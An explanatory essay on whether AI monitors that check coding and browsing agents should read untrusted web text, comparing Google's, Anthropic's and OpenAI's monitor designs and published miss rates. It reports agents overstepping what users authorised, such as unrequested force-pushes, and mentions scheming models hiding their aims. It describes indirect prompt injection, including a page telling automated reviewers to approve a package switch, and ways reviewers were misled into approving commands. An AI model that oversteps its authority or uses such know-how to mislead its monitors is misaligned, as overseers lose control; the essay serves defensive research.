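# Untrusted search results as an input to trusted AI monitors

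## Why a well-meaning monitor can still be misled by what it reads

A trusted monitor is an AI model that checks the actions or outputs of another AI system and that its overseers judge unlikely to work against them. The system it checks, called the supervised agent, is typically a language model that writes code, runs commands or sends messages with little human attention to each step. AI control, the study of safety measures meant to hold even if the supervised model is hostile, relies on such monitors because people cannot read everything a fast, busy agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors. Its open problems include how to oversee "untrusted smarter systems" with a mix of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems".

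Some monitors might work better if they could search the web. But they would then read text written by strangers, some of whom may want them to reach the wrong verdict. Whether overseers should accept that risk depends partly on what they mean by "trusted".

### Disposition and input robustness

Calling a monitor "trusted" can conflate two properties, disposition and input robustness. Disposition is what a model tends to aim at. Overseers who trust a monitor usually trust its disposition, meaning they believe it is trying to catch harmful actions and does not want to help the agent hide them. Input robustness is how far a model's judgment stays correct when someone has shaped the text it reads in order to mislead it. Casper and Mindermann question both properties in different parts of their agenda. They point out that nobody has verified the alignment of AI overseers, which is a concern about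 disposition, and that monitors are vulnerable to adversarial attack, which is a concern about input robustness. Monitors would still be vulnerable to these attacks if their alignment were verified.

Suppose an honest auditor must decide from a folder of invoices whether a company's accounts are sound. A forger prepares a folder for an unsound company that matches a sound company's folder in every respect the auditor can check. The auditor has the same evidence in both cases and will give the same verdict, so one of the verdicts is wrong. A more honest auditor would do no better, though one who telephoned the bank might. The forger can even exploit the auditor's honesty, because a conscientious auditor follows the evidence. Being hard to deceive doesn't make a monitor trustworthy either, since it could detect every forgery and still approve an accomplice's work.

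In AI control, one common reason to trust a model's disposition is that the model seems too weak to plot against its overseers. But that weakness doesn't help it spot forgeries, and probably makes it worse at doing so.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. A monitor fits this description fairly well. Its privilege is the power to approve actions, so an outsider who can trick it into approving a harmful one does not need to corrupt its aims.

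A well-meaning monitor can still make mistakes, but nothing above establishes that it makes them often. How often it does has to be measured, usually by the miss rate (also called the false-negative rate), which is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through.

### One lookup, step by step

A language model's training data end at some date, called its knowledge cutoff, so the model does not learn from them about later changes to software. Suppose a coding agent asks to replace a software library, a package of ready-made code that a program depends on, with a "successor" because, it says, the maintainers withdrew the old library last week. If the monitor's knowledge cutoff was eight months ago, its training cannot confirm or refute the claim. Without a search, it must either accept the claim unverified or block a change that may be urgent, for example if the maintainers found a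 security hole.

With a search tool, the monitor has a third option. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search feature of its Claude models, outlines how an ordinary assistant typically looks something up, and a monitor could do the same. The model first decides from the material in front of it whether to search, then writes a query. In the library case, most of the words in that query will come from the agent's request: the name of the old library, the name of the alleged successor, perhaps the word "withdrawn". So the agent that the monitor is supposed to check influences what the monitor finds.

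A search engine then ranks the pages in its index by how well they match the query, how many other sites link to them, and how recent they are, among other factors. A high rank is at best indirect evidence that a page is true. There may also be very few pages about an event that happened a week ago.

For each page, the search returns an address, a title, the date of the last update and some content. A search engine built for people would show only a line or two, enough to decide whether to click. In the basic version of Claude's tool, every result goes straight into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a short program that keeps what is relevant, which saves computation. A false page about the successor is highly relevant, so there is no reason to expect this kind of filter to stop it.

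If the search extracts don't settle the question, the model can fetch a page in full. The software developer Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a safeguard that lets Claude's fetching tool open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. This prevents an attacker from using the model to send out private data inside a web address, but it does nothing about what the fetched page contains.

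Finally, the surrounding software combines everything into a single input: the overseers' instructions to the monitor, the agent's request, the proposed code change, the monitor's notes so far, and any text the search or browsing tool has supplied. The model processes all of it together and produces either a verdict or another query. Anthropic notes that this cycle can repeat several times within one request, so a page from an early round can influence what the model looks for in a later one.

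### Why nothing separates instructions from data

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and the pages it has just fetched as one continuous string, even though they look distinct on a screen. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from that string. Providers insert role tags to label one stretch as the user's request and another as the output of a tool. These tags help, but the model has to learn their meaning from training, and what it learns is looser than what the designers intended.

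Ye and colleagues tested this by wrapping the same snippets of neutral text in each kind of tag and training a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a given word. They then stripped all the tags from a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier still identified the model's reasoning as reasoning, almost as strongly as before, even when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as the user's text. The model evidently inferred who was speaking largely from the style of the text, and the official label was one clue among several. The researchers conclude that roles are "soft inferences" rather than the hard boundaries the designers wanted.

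Engineers have removed a similar flaw from older technologies. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the equipment. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Attackers also used to type commands into web forms and have the database run them, until developers adopted parameterised queries. David C explains that with these queries, the database engine can never interpret a submitted value as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it processes instructions and data together as one sequence of text.

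Developers have called the exploitation of this gap prompt injection since 2022. At first they mostly pictured a user typing hostile text directly into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the system can leave commands in a web page, an email or a document and wait for the system to retrieve them. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that, for a model with retrieval, processing an untrusted page is like running a stranger's program. They also found that a model influenced by injected text may search for more evidence to support it and may be selective about the sources it shows, so reading more may not correct a misled monitor.

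Present designs lack a boundary between instructions and data, and researchers have tried to supply one. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and gives a way to estimate it. The test puts a stray instruction in the part of the input meant for instructions, and then in the part meant for data. A model separates the two well if it obeys the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a change to the architecture itself, reports that none of the models in the 2024 study did this reliably.

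A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In a standard model, a word gets the same list whether it appears in the overseers' instructions or in data such as a stranger's page. ASIDE pairs up the numbers for every data token and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This distinguishes data from instructions from the model's first layer onward, and an attacker cannot undo it with anything written on a page. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no training against attacks, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher on separation than the same models with textual markers alone. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard benchmark, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

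This method would suit a monitor that searches, because its software can always identify which text came from the search tool. But the model must also have learned not to obey text it recognizes as data, and the 28.1% suggests how incomplete that learning can be.

Commercial models have become better at resisting these attacks, mainly through training. Willison, who has warned about the attacks for years, wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' efforts appear to make them much harder to carry out, and in August that he wanted more independent confirmation of the boldest claims. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, still count adversarial natural-language instructions among the unresolved problems of web security. Test results also depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. An adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence it has to beat,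 may succeed even against a model that recognises every familiar trick.

### Obeying a page and believing it

Even if someone completely solved the boundary problem, so that the monitor never followed instructions in the text it retrieved, the monitor could still accept false claims in that text as true.

Search results can contain planted instructions or misleading content. A planted instruction is a command hidden in retrieved content and addressed to the model that reads it. An attack that uses one is called indirect prompt injection. Misleading content leads the reader to a false conclusion without giving a command, either because it is false or because its author has selected what to include. For example, a page containing only true sentences could list real defects of the old library and praise the new one, but leave out that nobody knows who publishes it. Google DeepMind researchers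 make a similar distinction in their catalogue of traps for AI agents, summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. One class hides instructions in parts of a page that human visitors never notice, such as comments in its code. Another tries to influence an agent's reasoning through emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content.

Planted instructions and misleading content need different remedies. A monitor can guard against planted instructions by treating nothing in retrieved content as an order, and it can follow that rule without knowing the facts. No such rule exists for misleading content, because the monitor searches the web in order to let what it reads change its mind. Discounting everything would make the search pointless, so the monitor has to work out which pages are true, often about events it has no other information about.

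In practice, injected instructions and misleading claims overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. For example, a claim that another reviewer has already cleared a package is not an order, but it may have the same effect as an order to approve the package.

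The library case contains both kinds of text. The monitor's search returns three pages. The first is a genuine notice from the old library's maintainers, who confirm that they withdrew it last week and name no replacement. Someone has added text to the second page telling automated reviewers to approve the switch. The third page falsely describes the successor as official but contains no instructions. A monitor that ignores all commands will disregard the instructions on the second page, but it may still believe the false claim on the third and approve the change, especially since the genuine notice confirms half of the agent's account. The agent may be hostile, or the same false page may have misled it too. Either way, the monitor should hold the change until it has better evidence about who publishes the successor.

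People who accept this still disagree about what the monitor should be allowed to read. Some would show it no outside text. Others would let it read freely and have its overseers contain the resulting errors. A third group would split the work between a reader, which sees the retrieved content and reports short answers, and a judge, which sees only those answers and decides. A fourth would restrict the monitor to sources its overseers have vetted and listed in advance. These groups disagree on four questions: how much a monitor gains by looking things up, whether a model can learn to ignore planted instructions, whether misleading content works without them, and how easily someone can put text in front of the monitor. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from AI judges, fact-checkers, search agents and systems that review an agent's actions. Little of it comes from monitors that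 search the web.

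## The view that the monitor should see no outside text

Some people would keep all outside text away from the monitor, because an attacker can use a web page to mislead it only if text from that page reaches it. If retrieved content never enters the monitor's input, planted instructions and false claims in that content cannot mislead it, however skilfully the attacker wrote them. This also protects against new kinds of attack, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise them.

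Let u be the user's request, a the agent's proposed action, and p the text of a web page. A monitor that sees no outside text produces a verdict V(u, a). Since p is not an input, the verdict on a given request and action is the same whatever p contains. Training a model to resist hostile pages gives weaker assurance. It lowers the success rate of attacks, but testers can measure that rate only for the attacks they thought to try.

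Keeping the monitor offline also removes the influence that the supervised agent would otherwise have over the monitor's search queries.

One objection is that a monitor that sees no outside text would know too little to judge well. Defenders reply that approving an action is easier than choosing one, and that harmful actions often look wrong next to the user's request, whatever led the agent to propose them. Google and Anthropic have both released products that rely on this reasoning. Their monitors review an agent's actions without searching the web, so they provide evidence of how well a monitor can judge without outside text, but only indirect evidence of what searching would add.

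### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome includes an agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as filling a shopping cart. A planning model built on Gemini reads the pages and chooses each step. Google trains the model on known attacks and directs it to favour the user's instructions over anything on a page. Even so, Parker (2025) accepts in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a model that reads untrusted pages is inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

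For that reason Google added a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes. The critic receives metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If the user asks for a T-shirt and the planner proposes adding one to the cart, the critic has to decide, without seeing the shop's page, whether that step serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the step, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic also helps decide which sites the agent may open.

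Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that it also has "a simpler job", since it only approves or rejects. This is convincing when the proposed action plainly doesn't match the request, for example if the user wanted a T-shirt and the planner proposes a bank transfer. It is less convincing when the right action depends on the page, because judging an action can then take as much information as choosing it did. If the user wanted the cheapest shirt in stock, the critic would need the prices to know whether the planner had picked the right one.

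Google's engineers test the whole browser agent with automatically generated hostile sites, but Parker gives no error rate for the critic. Neither does Berschadski (2026), whose *Future Mode Part 2* describes the same metadata-only design eight months later. Anthropic has published more about its own version.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. As a safeguard, it originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and the reasons for it.

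The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without the classifier's approval. It needs approval for shell commands, web fetches and most other actions that could do serious harm. For each of these, the software prepares a record of the session that includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issued), but leaves out the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned.

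Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming to own the files it is trying to delete. Removing the tool results keeps the classifier from reading the files and web pages where planted instructions are usually found. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier can catch this attempt without seeing the file, because the user did not ask for the secrets to be sent anywhere.

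The same reasoning covers other causes of harm. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, make an honest mistake, fall for a planted instruction or pursue a goal of its own. The remedy in each case is to block the action, so the classifier often doesn't need to identify the cause. It can also stop a model that hides its real reasoning, if the resulting action looks harmful.

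The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software escalates to the user.

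Anthropic also runs a separate probe on tool results before they reach the agent. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to it. The probe protects the agent rather than the classifier, which doesn't receive the results.

### How the classifier performed

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

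| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The miss rates rise because the second stage considers only what the first has flagged. It can clear false alarms but cannot recover a miss. The 17% is also a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

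In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a loose remark from the user as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Web pages would not have helped in these cases, because the classifier already had the user's remark and misinterpreted it.

When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the overeagerness test. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input.

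This is the most direct evidence for withholding text, and it's fairly thin. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the drop, and the test set is small. Anthropic also added the agent's own text and the tool results at the same time, so the agent's excuses might account for the whole effect. The tool results were whatever the agent happened to collect, while a monitor that looks up one doubtful claim would be reading something more relevant.

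A later result seems at first to point the other way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or holds unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Apollo had shared and a further set that Anthropic never saw.

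More context hurt in one test and helped in another, most likely because the contexts were so different. Claude Code's own software can check the state of a repository and report it in a few words, which gives outsiders little chance to influence the classifier. I think the strongest version of this view excludes text that other people wrote but allows facts that the overseers' software can establish on its own.

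The August post also compares auto mode with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, as their attention faded with repetition. They worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. The test also suited a monitor that reads only commands, because the danger was visible in the command itself.

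The table describes an earlier version of the classifier. The three tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now gives Sonnet 5 as the default.

### Influence that passes through the agent

The verdict V(u, a) does not depend directly on the page p, but the action a may, because the agent reads the page before proposing an action. The full expression is therefore V(u, a(u, p)). An attacker who can't address the monitor directly can still try to change what the agent asks it to approve. The attack works if the page can steer the agent into proposing a harmful action that looks acceptable given the user's request u.

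The companies acknowledge that web content can still affect the monitor indirectly, through the agent. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". Anthropic writes that an injection that hijacks the main agent may then get past the classifier too, and gives this as the reason for its probe. Brave, which makes a rival browser, keeps raw web content away from its own "alignment checker" but warns that a hostile page can shape the agent's output to attack the checker.

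Brave's warning points to a further weakness, which is that outside text can reach the monitor through the agent's own actions. Some actions contain text, such as the body of an email or the code in a script, and a monitor has to read that text to judge the action. Anthropic tells its classifier to work out what a script would do before allowing it to run, so if the agent has copied words from a web page into the script, the classifier will read them. Brave's checker is probably more exposed because it reads the agent's response, whereas Anthropic strips out the agent's prose and its descriptions of its tool calls.

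Outside influence can also arrive under a more trusted label. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction when the first agent delegates the task, while the software can still tell that no user wrote it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read hijacked it.

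In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured which unnecessary actions various safeguards would permit, which required Claude Code's agent to propose particular calls. When they put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented, so they had to move the instruction elsewhere to get a meaningful verdict. Allowing the calls is reasonable if the user really wrote the message, but it means that the design depends on keeping everyone else's text out of that message.

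Anthropic answers that an attack has to beat two defences in succession. It must get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier, which never saw the hostile text, independently classes as safe and in line with the user's wishes. For the August post, Trajectory Labs, a company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Since the agents already resisted nearly every attack, the test shows very little about what the classifier adds. The attackers had also tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model rather than against auto mode.

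Later that month, a security researcher found that harmful commands could still get through, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

### What an action cannot show about itself

Even when the agent is honest and there is no attacker, a monitor that sees only requests and actions loses provenance, the record of where information came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" on a computing cluster. If the user never mentioned that name, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found it by querying the cluster or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

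The documentation describes a rule for one version of the problem. Sometimes an agent proposes to delete a whole folder and identifies it only by a variable whose value came from the output of an earlier command. The classifier never received that output, so it can't identify the folder, and by default it blocks the deletion. Anthropic lets the agent try again with the folder's actual location written into the command. The classifier can then identify the folder, though it still has no record of how the agent chose it.

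Numbers raise the same difficulty. In a banking task that Sharma and colleagues use, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The current payment is 1,100 and the notice gives an increase of 100, so the right amount is 1,200. Auto mode approved 1,200 and refused payments of 0 and 0.01, but those two amounts are odd for rent even without the notice. To tell 1,200 from 1,300, a monitor would need the information in the notice. The notice is also one of the places where the benchmark plants hostile text, so the monitor could check the figure only by reading the kind of document that this view would withhold from it.

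The same command may also do different things in different environments. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but different code inside the tool. A monitor given only the request and the command has no basis for treating the twins differently.

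With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. A better model might be more cautious, but it still wouldn't see the code that distinguishes the twins.

Wu and colleagues then varied what their own approver, also a language model, could read:

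| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue, including tool results | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a report of the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and a report of its effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the dialogue made the approver more suspicious of everything, so it prevented more harm but also blocked more of the harmless twins. The report of effects allowed it to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues produced this report by running each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and recording what changed. Once the approver had the report, the dialogue no longer seemed to help. The last two rows differ by only seven tasks, each run once, which is too little evidence to conclude that the dialogue made the approver worse.

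These results give some support to keeping the monitor's input narrow, since a short factual report helped more than a long transcript. But the report can still contain outside text, because it can include the changed lines of a file, and an attacker might write those lines to influence the approver. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### The library case

The coding agent in the earlier example proposes to replace a software library, claiming that the maintainers withdrew it last week. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, so the classifier would not see that claim. Its input would be the user's original request, perhaps to repair a failing build, and a command to install an unfamiliar package.

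The monitor would probably block the command. The default rules exempt packages that the project already lists, but the successor is not one of them. They also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. If a false page is promoting the successor, the monitor is right to block the command, and it does so without seeing the page.

The monitor would do the same if the successor were genuine. The withdrawal happened after the monitor's knowledge cutoff, and neither the request nor the command shows whether it took place. Running the installation in a sealed copy of the project could expose a package that deletes files, but it could not show who publishes the package or what the old maintainers announced. If they withdrew the library because of a security hole, delaying the replacement leaves the project vulnerable for longer.

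The monitor can pass the decision to a person, who can look up the announcement. This works best when it happens rarely. According to the August post, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to an occasional large decision than to many small ones. A team that replaces a library twice a year can ask someone each time, but an agent that updates hundreds of packages overnight would have to wait until morning unless its overseers let the changes through unchecked.

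## The view that the monitor should read freely and its errors be contained

Some people would let the monitor read whatever it finds useful, accepting that a hostile page will occasionally mislead it. They argue that a monitor judges badly without evidence, that stronger models resist manipulation better, and that the systems around the monitor can limit the damage when it errs. For example, an agent that updates hundreds of packages overnight would not have to wait until morning if its monitor could look up the maintainers' announcements.

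A rough calculation shows how these points combine. Let g be the average harm that a lookup prevents when nobody has tampered with the results, q the share of lookups in which somebody has, m the chance that the tampering misleads the monitor, and c the average cost of the resulting mistake. Searching does more good than harm if

(1 − q)g > qmc

Better evidence raises g, stronger models lower m, and containment lowers c, so searching can be worthwhile even if m never reaches zero. The weak point is q, which varies with the action being checked. An attacker who wants a particular action approved will tamper with the results for that action, so q tends to be highest where a mistake would do the most harm.

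There is some evidence that g can be large. The approver that Wu and colleagues tested prevented far more harm once it could read a report of what a command had done. A monitor may also need little evidence. In a post about its code reviewer, OpenAI reports that refuting a proposed change usually takes only targeted checks, while writing a correct one often takes a broad search. Looking up a single announcement would be a targeted check, though a web page is easier to fake than a report from the overseers' own software.

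The evidence on m is mixed. Early attackers could put commands in a Wikipedia article. OpenAI reports that smarter models are less vulnerable to this, but that attackers have moved on to subtler methods. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but concedes that using such a model is not always feasible or affordable. Overseers who choose a stronger monitor also can no longer rely on it being too weak to plot against them.

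### How Auto-review works

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as part of its programming agent Codex, partly follows this view. Codex normally runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment). By default, it can read files, edit one designated part of the file system and run local commands there, but it has no network access.

Users previously had to approve each action that crossed the sandbox boundary or switch to Full Access, which removes the boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent approval requests push people into unsafe habits. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. An August 2026 update lets administrators require Auto-review for chosen models and block Full Access, according to change notes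 reproduced in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026).

With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the requests. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists what reaches this reviewer: commands that ask for wider permissions, network connections the sandbox has blocked, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to connected apps that need approval, and visits to new websites. The reviewer never sees actions the sandbox already allows. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

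Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's prose and the output of its tools, along with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the exact action awaiting approval. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. According to a comment in the reviewer's original code, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer often needs the evidence a tool returned to decide whether an action is justified. In one of the accompanying tests, the user asks Codex to check whether a code repository is public and then, if needed, to upload a correction. Whether the repository is public appears only in a tool's output.

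Tool outputs can carry planted instructions, so the code includes instructions for the reviewer to treat the whole record as untrusted evidence and ignore any attempt in it to force an approval. The software also shortens long entries and marks the cuts, and the reviewer is instructed to be more cautious when text is missing. These instructions depend on the model distinguishing commands from data, which current models do imperfectly.

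The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as looking at a file, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. The documentation does not mention web search, but the original code, from March 2026, switches off both of Codex's search features for the reviewer and aborts the review if either stays on. The code does let the reviewer connect to any network address already approved for the main agent. The record it prepares includes the main agent's search queries but not the results, although the agent may repeat what it found in its messages. Another Codex feature, which looks for faults in code changes, also runs without web search, according to *Code Review*, a comparison of four agent systems. Auto-review is therefore evidence about a monitor that reads outside text when the agent's tools bring it in, not about one that searches for itself.

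When the reviewer denies an action, it sends the agent its reasons. The software also tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, but to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, the software ends the agent's turn. A user can override a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

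### The published figures

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning, as the reviewer:

| Test set | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, from OpenAI's own use | Approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic injection cases: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outsiders | Denied | 99.3% |
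| All synthetic injection cases, including destructive deletion and data tampering | Denied | 90.2% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent sessions | At least one action denied | 96.1% |

The researchers calculated the 99.1% by comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. The figure therefore measures agreement with users, some of whom may have approved things they shouldn't have. The remaining 0.9% would be six or seven denials in 720 reviews, about the number in the illustration above. All seven of those denials could have blocked actions a user would have allowed. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so even a very accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms.

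The miss rate on injection cases rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when deletion and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of these extra cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, much of the increase comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful, not from successful deception. The MonitoringBench figure may overstate the reviewer's performance for another reason. A session counts as caught if the reviewer denies any action in it, so a false alarm about a harmless step could count as a catch.

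None of these figures measures how the reviewer performs against someone trying to deceive the reviewer itself. OpenAI had people and AI systems try this, and both found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often the attempts succeeded. They say OpenAI is working on fixes but does not expect this class of system to provide "deterministic guarantees".

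They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, which strategically hides its aims. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor, or make a harmful request look innocent.

In their tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. This supports using a strong model as the judge, but the post doesn't report how large the improvement was or compare the reviewer with a version that is given no tool outputs. Anthropic tested different actions, so the two companies' results can't be used to determine which chose the better input.

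### Manipulation as social engineering

OpenAI argues for containment in the March 2026 post that compares prompt injection to the manipulation of people. One common defence is a filter that tries to separate attacks from ordinary content in incoming text. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that took the form of a routine work email and succeeded half the time in testing.

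Companies already face this problem with customer service staff. A clerk who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie about missing parcels, and training won't make the clerk impossible to fool. So the company's software also caps refunds. If a clerk can approve at most 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each, liars can take no more than $1,000 a day through that clerk, however persuasive they are. OpenAI recommends giving an AI system the controls a company would place on a human employee in the same position.

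OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where the controls belong. A source is any route by which an attacker can influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so designers can prevent harm by restricting the sink even if they can't clean up the source. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it, even if nobody has recognised the page that prompted it as hostile.

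OpenAI places similar limits on its own use of Codex. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. The company also restricts Codex's web searches to a stored index. Codex's manual says the index reduces exposure to hostile live pages but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

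Course slides from UT Austin support the same approach, pointing out that a defence made up only of instructions "asks the attacked component to police itself".

### What a wrong approval removes

For an agent, containment means that something else, often the monitor, can still stop a harmful action after a page has misled the agent. If a page misleads the monitor into approving that action, the monitor no longer contains the agent's mistake. In source-sink terms, the web pages are the monitor's source and its power to approve is the sink.

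Some containment does carry over. Auto-review can approve only the action under review, and its approval doesn't widen the sandbox for later actions. If OpenAI's network policy blocks a destination, a misled reviewer can't approve access to it. Fixed limits like these cap the damage from a wrong approval, just as a refund limit caps the loss when a customer deceives a clerk.

But fixed limits work only for harms that someone can describe in advance. An overseer can write a rule that blocks a known bad website, but a rule that blocks every malicious package while allowing every legitimate successor to an old library is much harder to write. An overseer who could write it wouldn't need a monitor for that decision. Monitors are most useful where no simple rule gives the right answer, which is also where a hard limit is least likely to exist. A package also has no obvious equivalent of a $50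 cap, because its code can use whatever access the project gives it.

Defenders of free reading can reply that other checks, such as a second monitor, could catch the monitor's errors. If two monitors were each misled by 10% of hostile pages independently, only 1% would mislead both. If they read the same pages and were misled by the same ones, the figure would still be 10%. Keeping the second monitor offline would avoid this, but then the overseers must decide what happens when the two disagree. If a change needs both approvals, the offline monitor will block an unfamiliar library however good the online evidence for it is. If one approval is enough, a page that misleads the online monitor will get the change approved.

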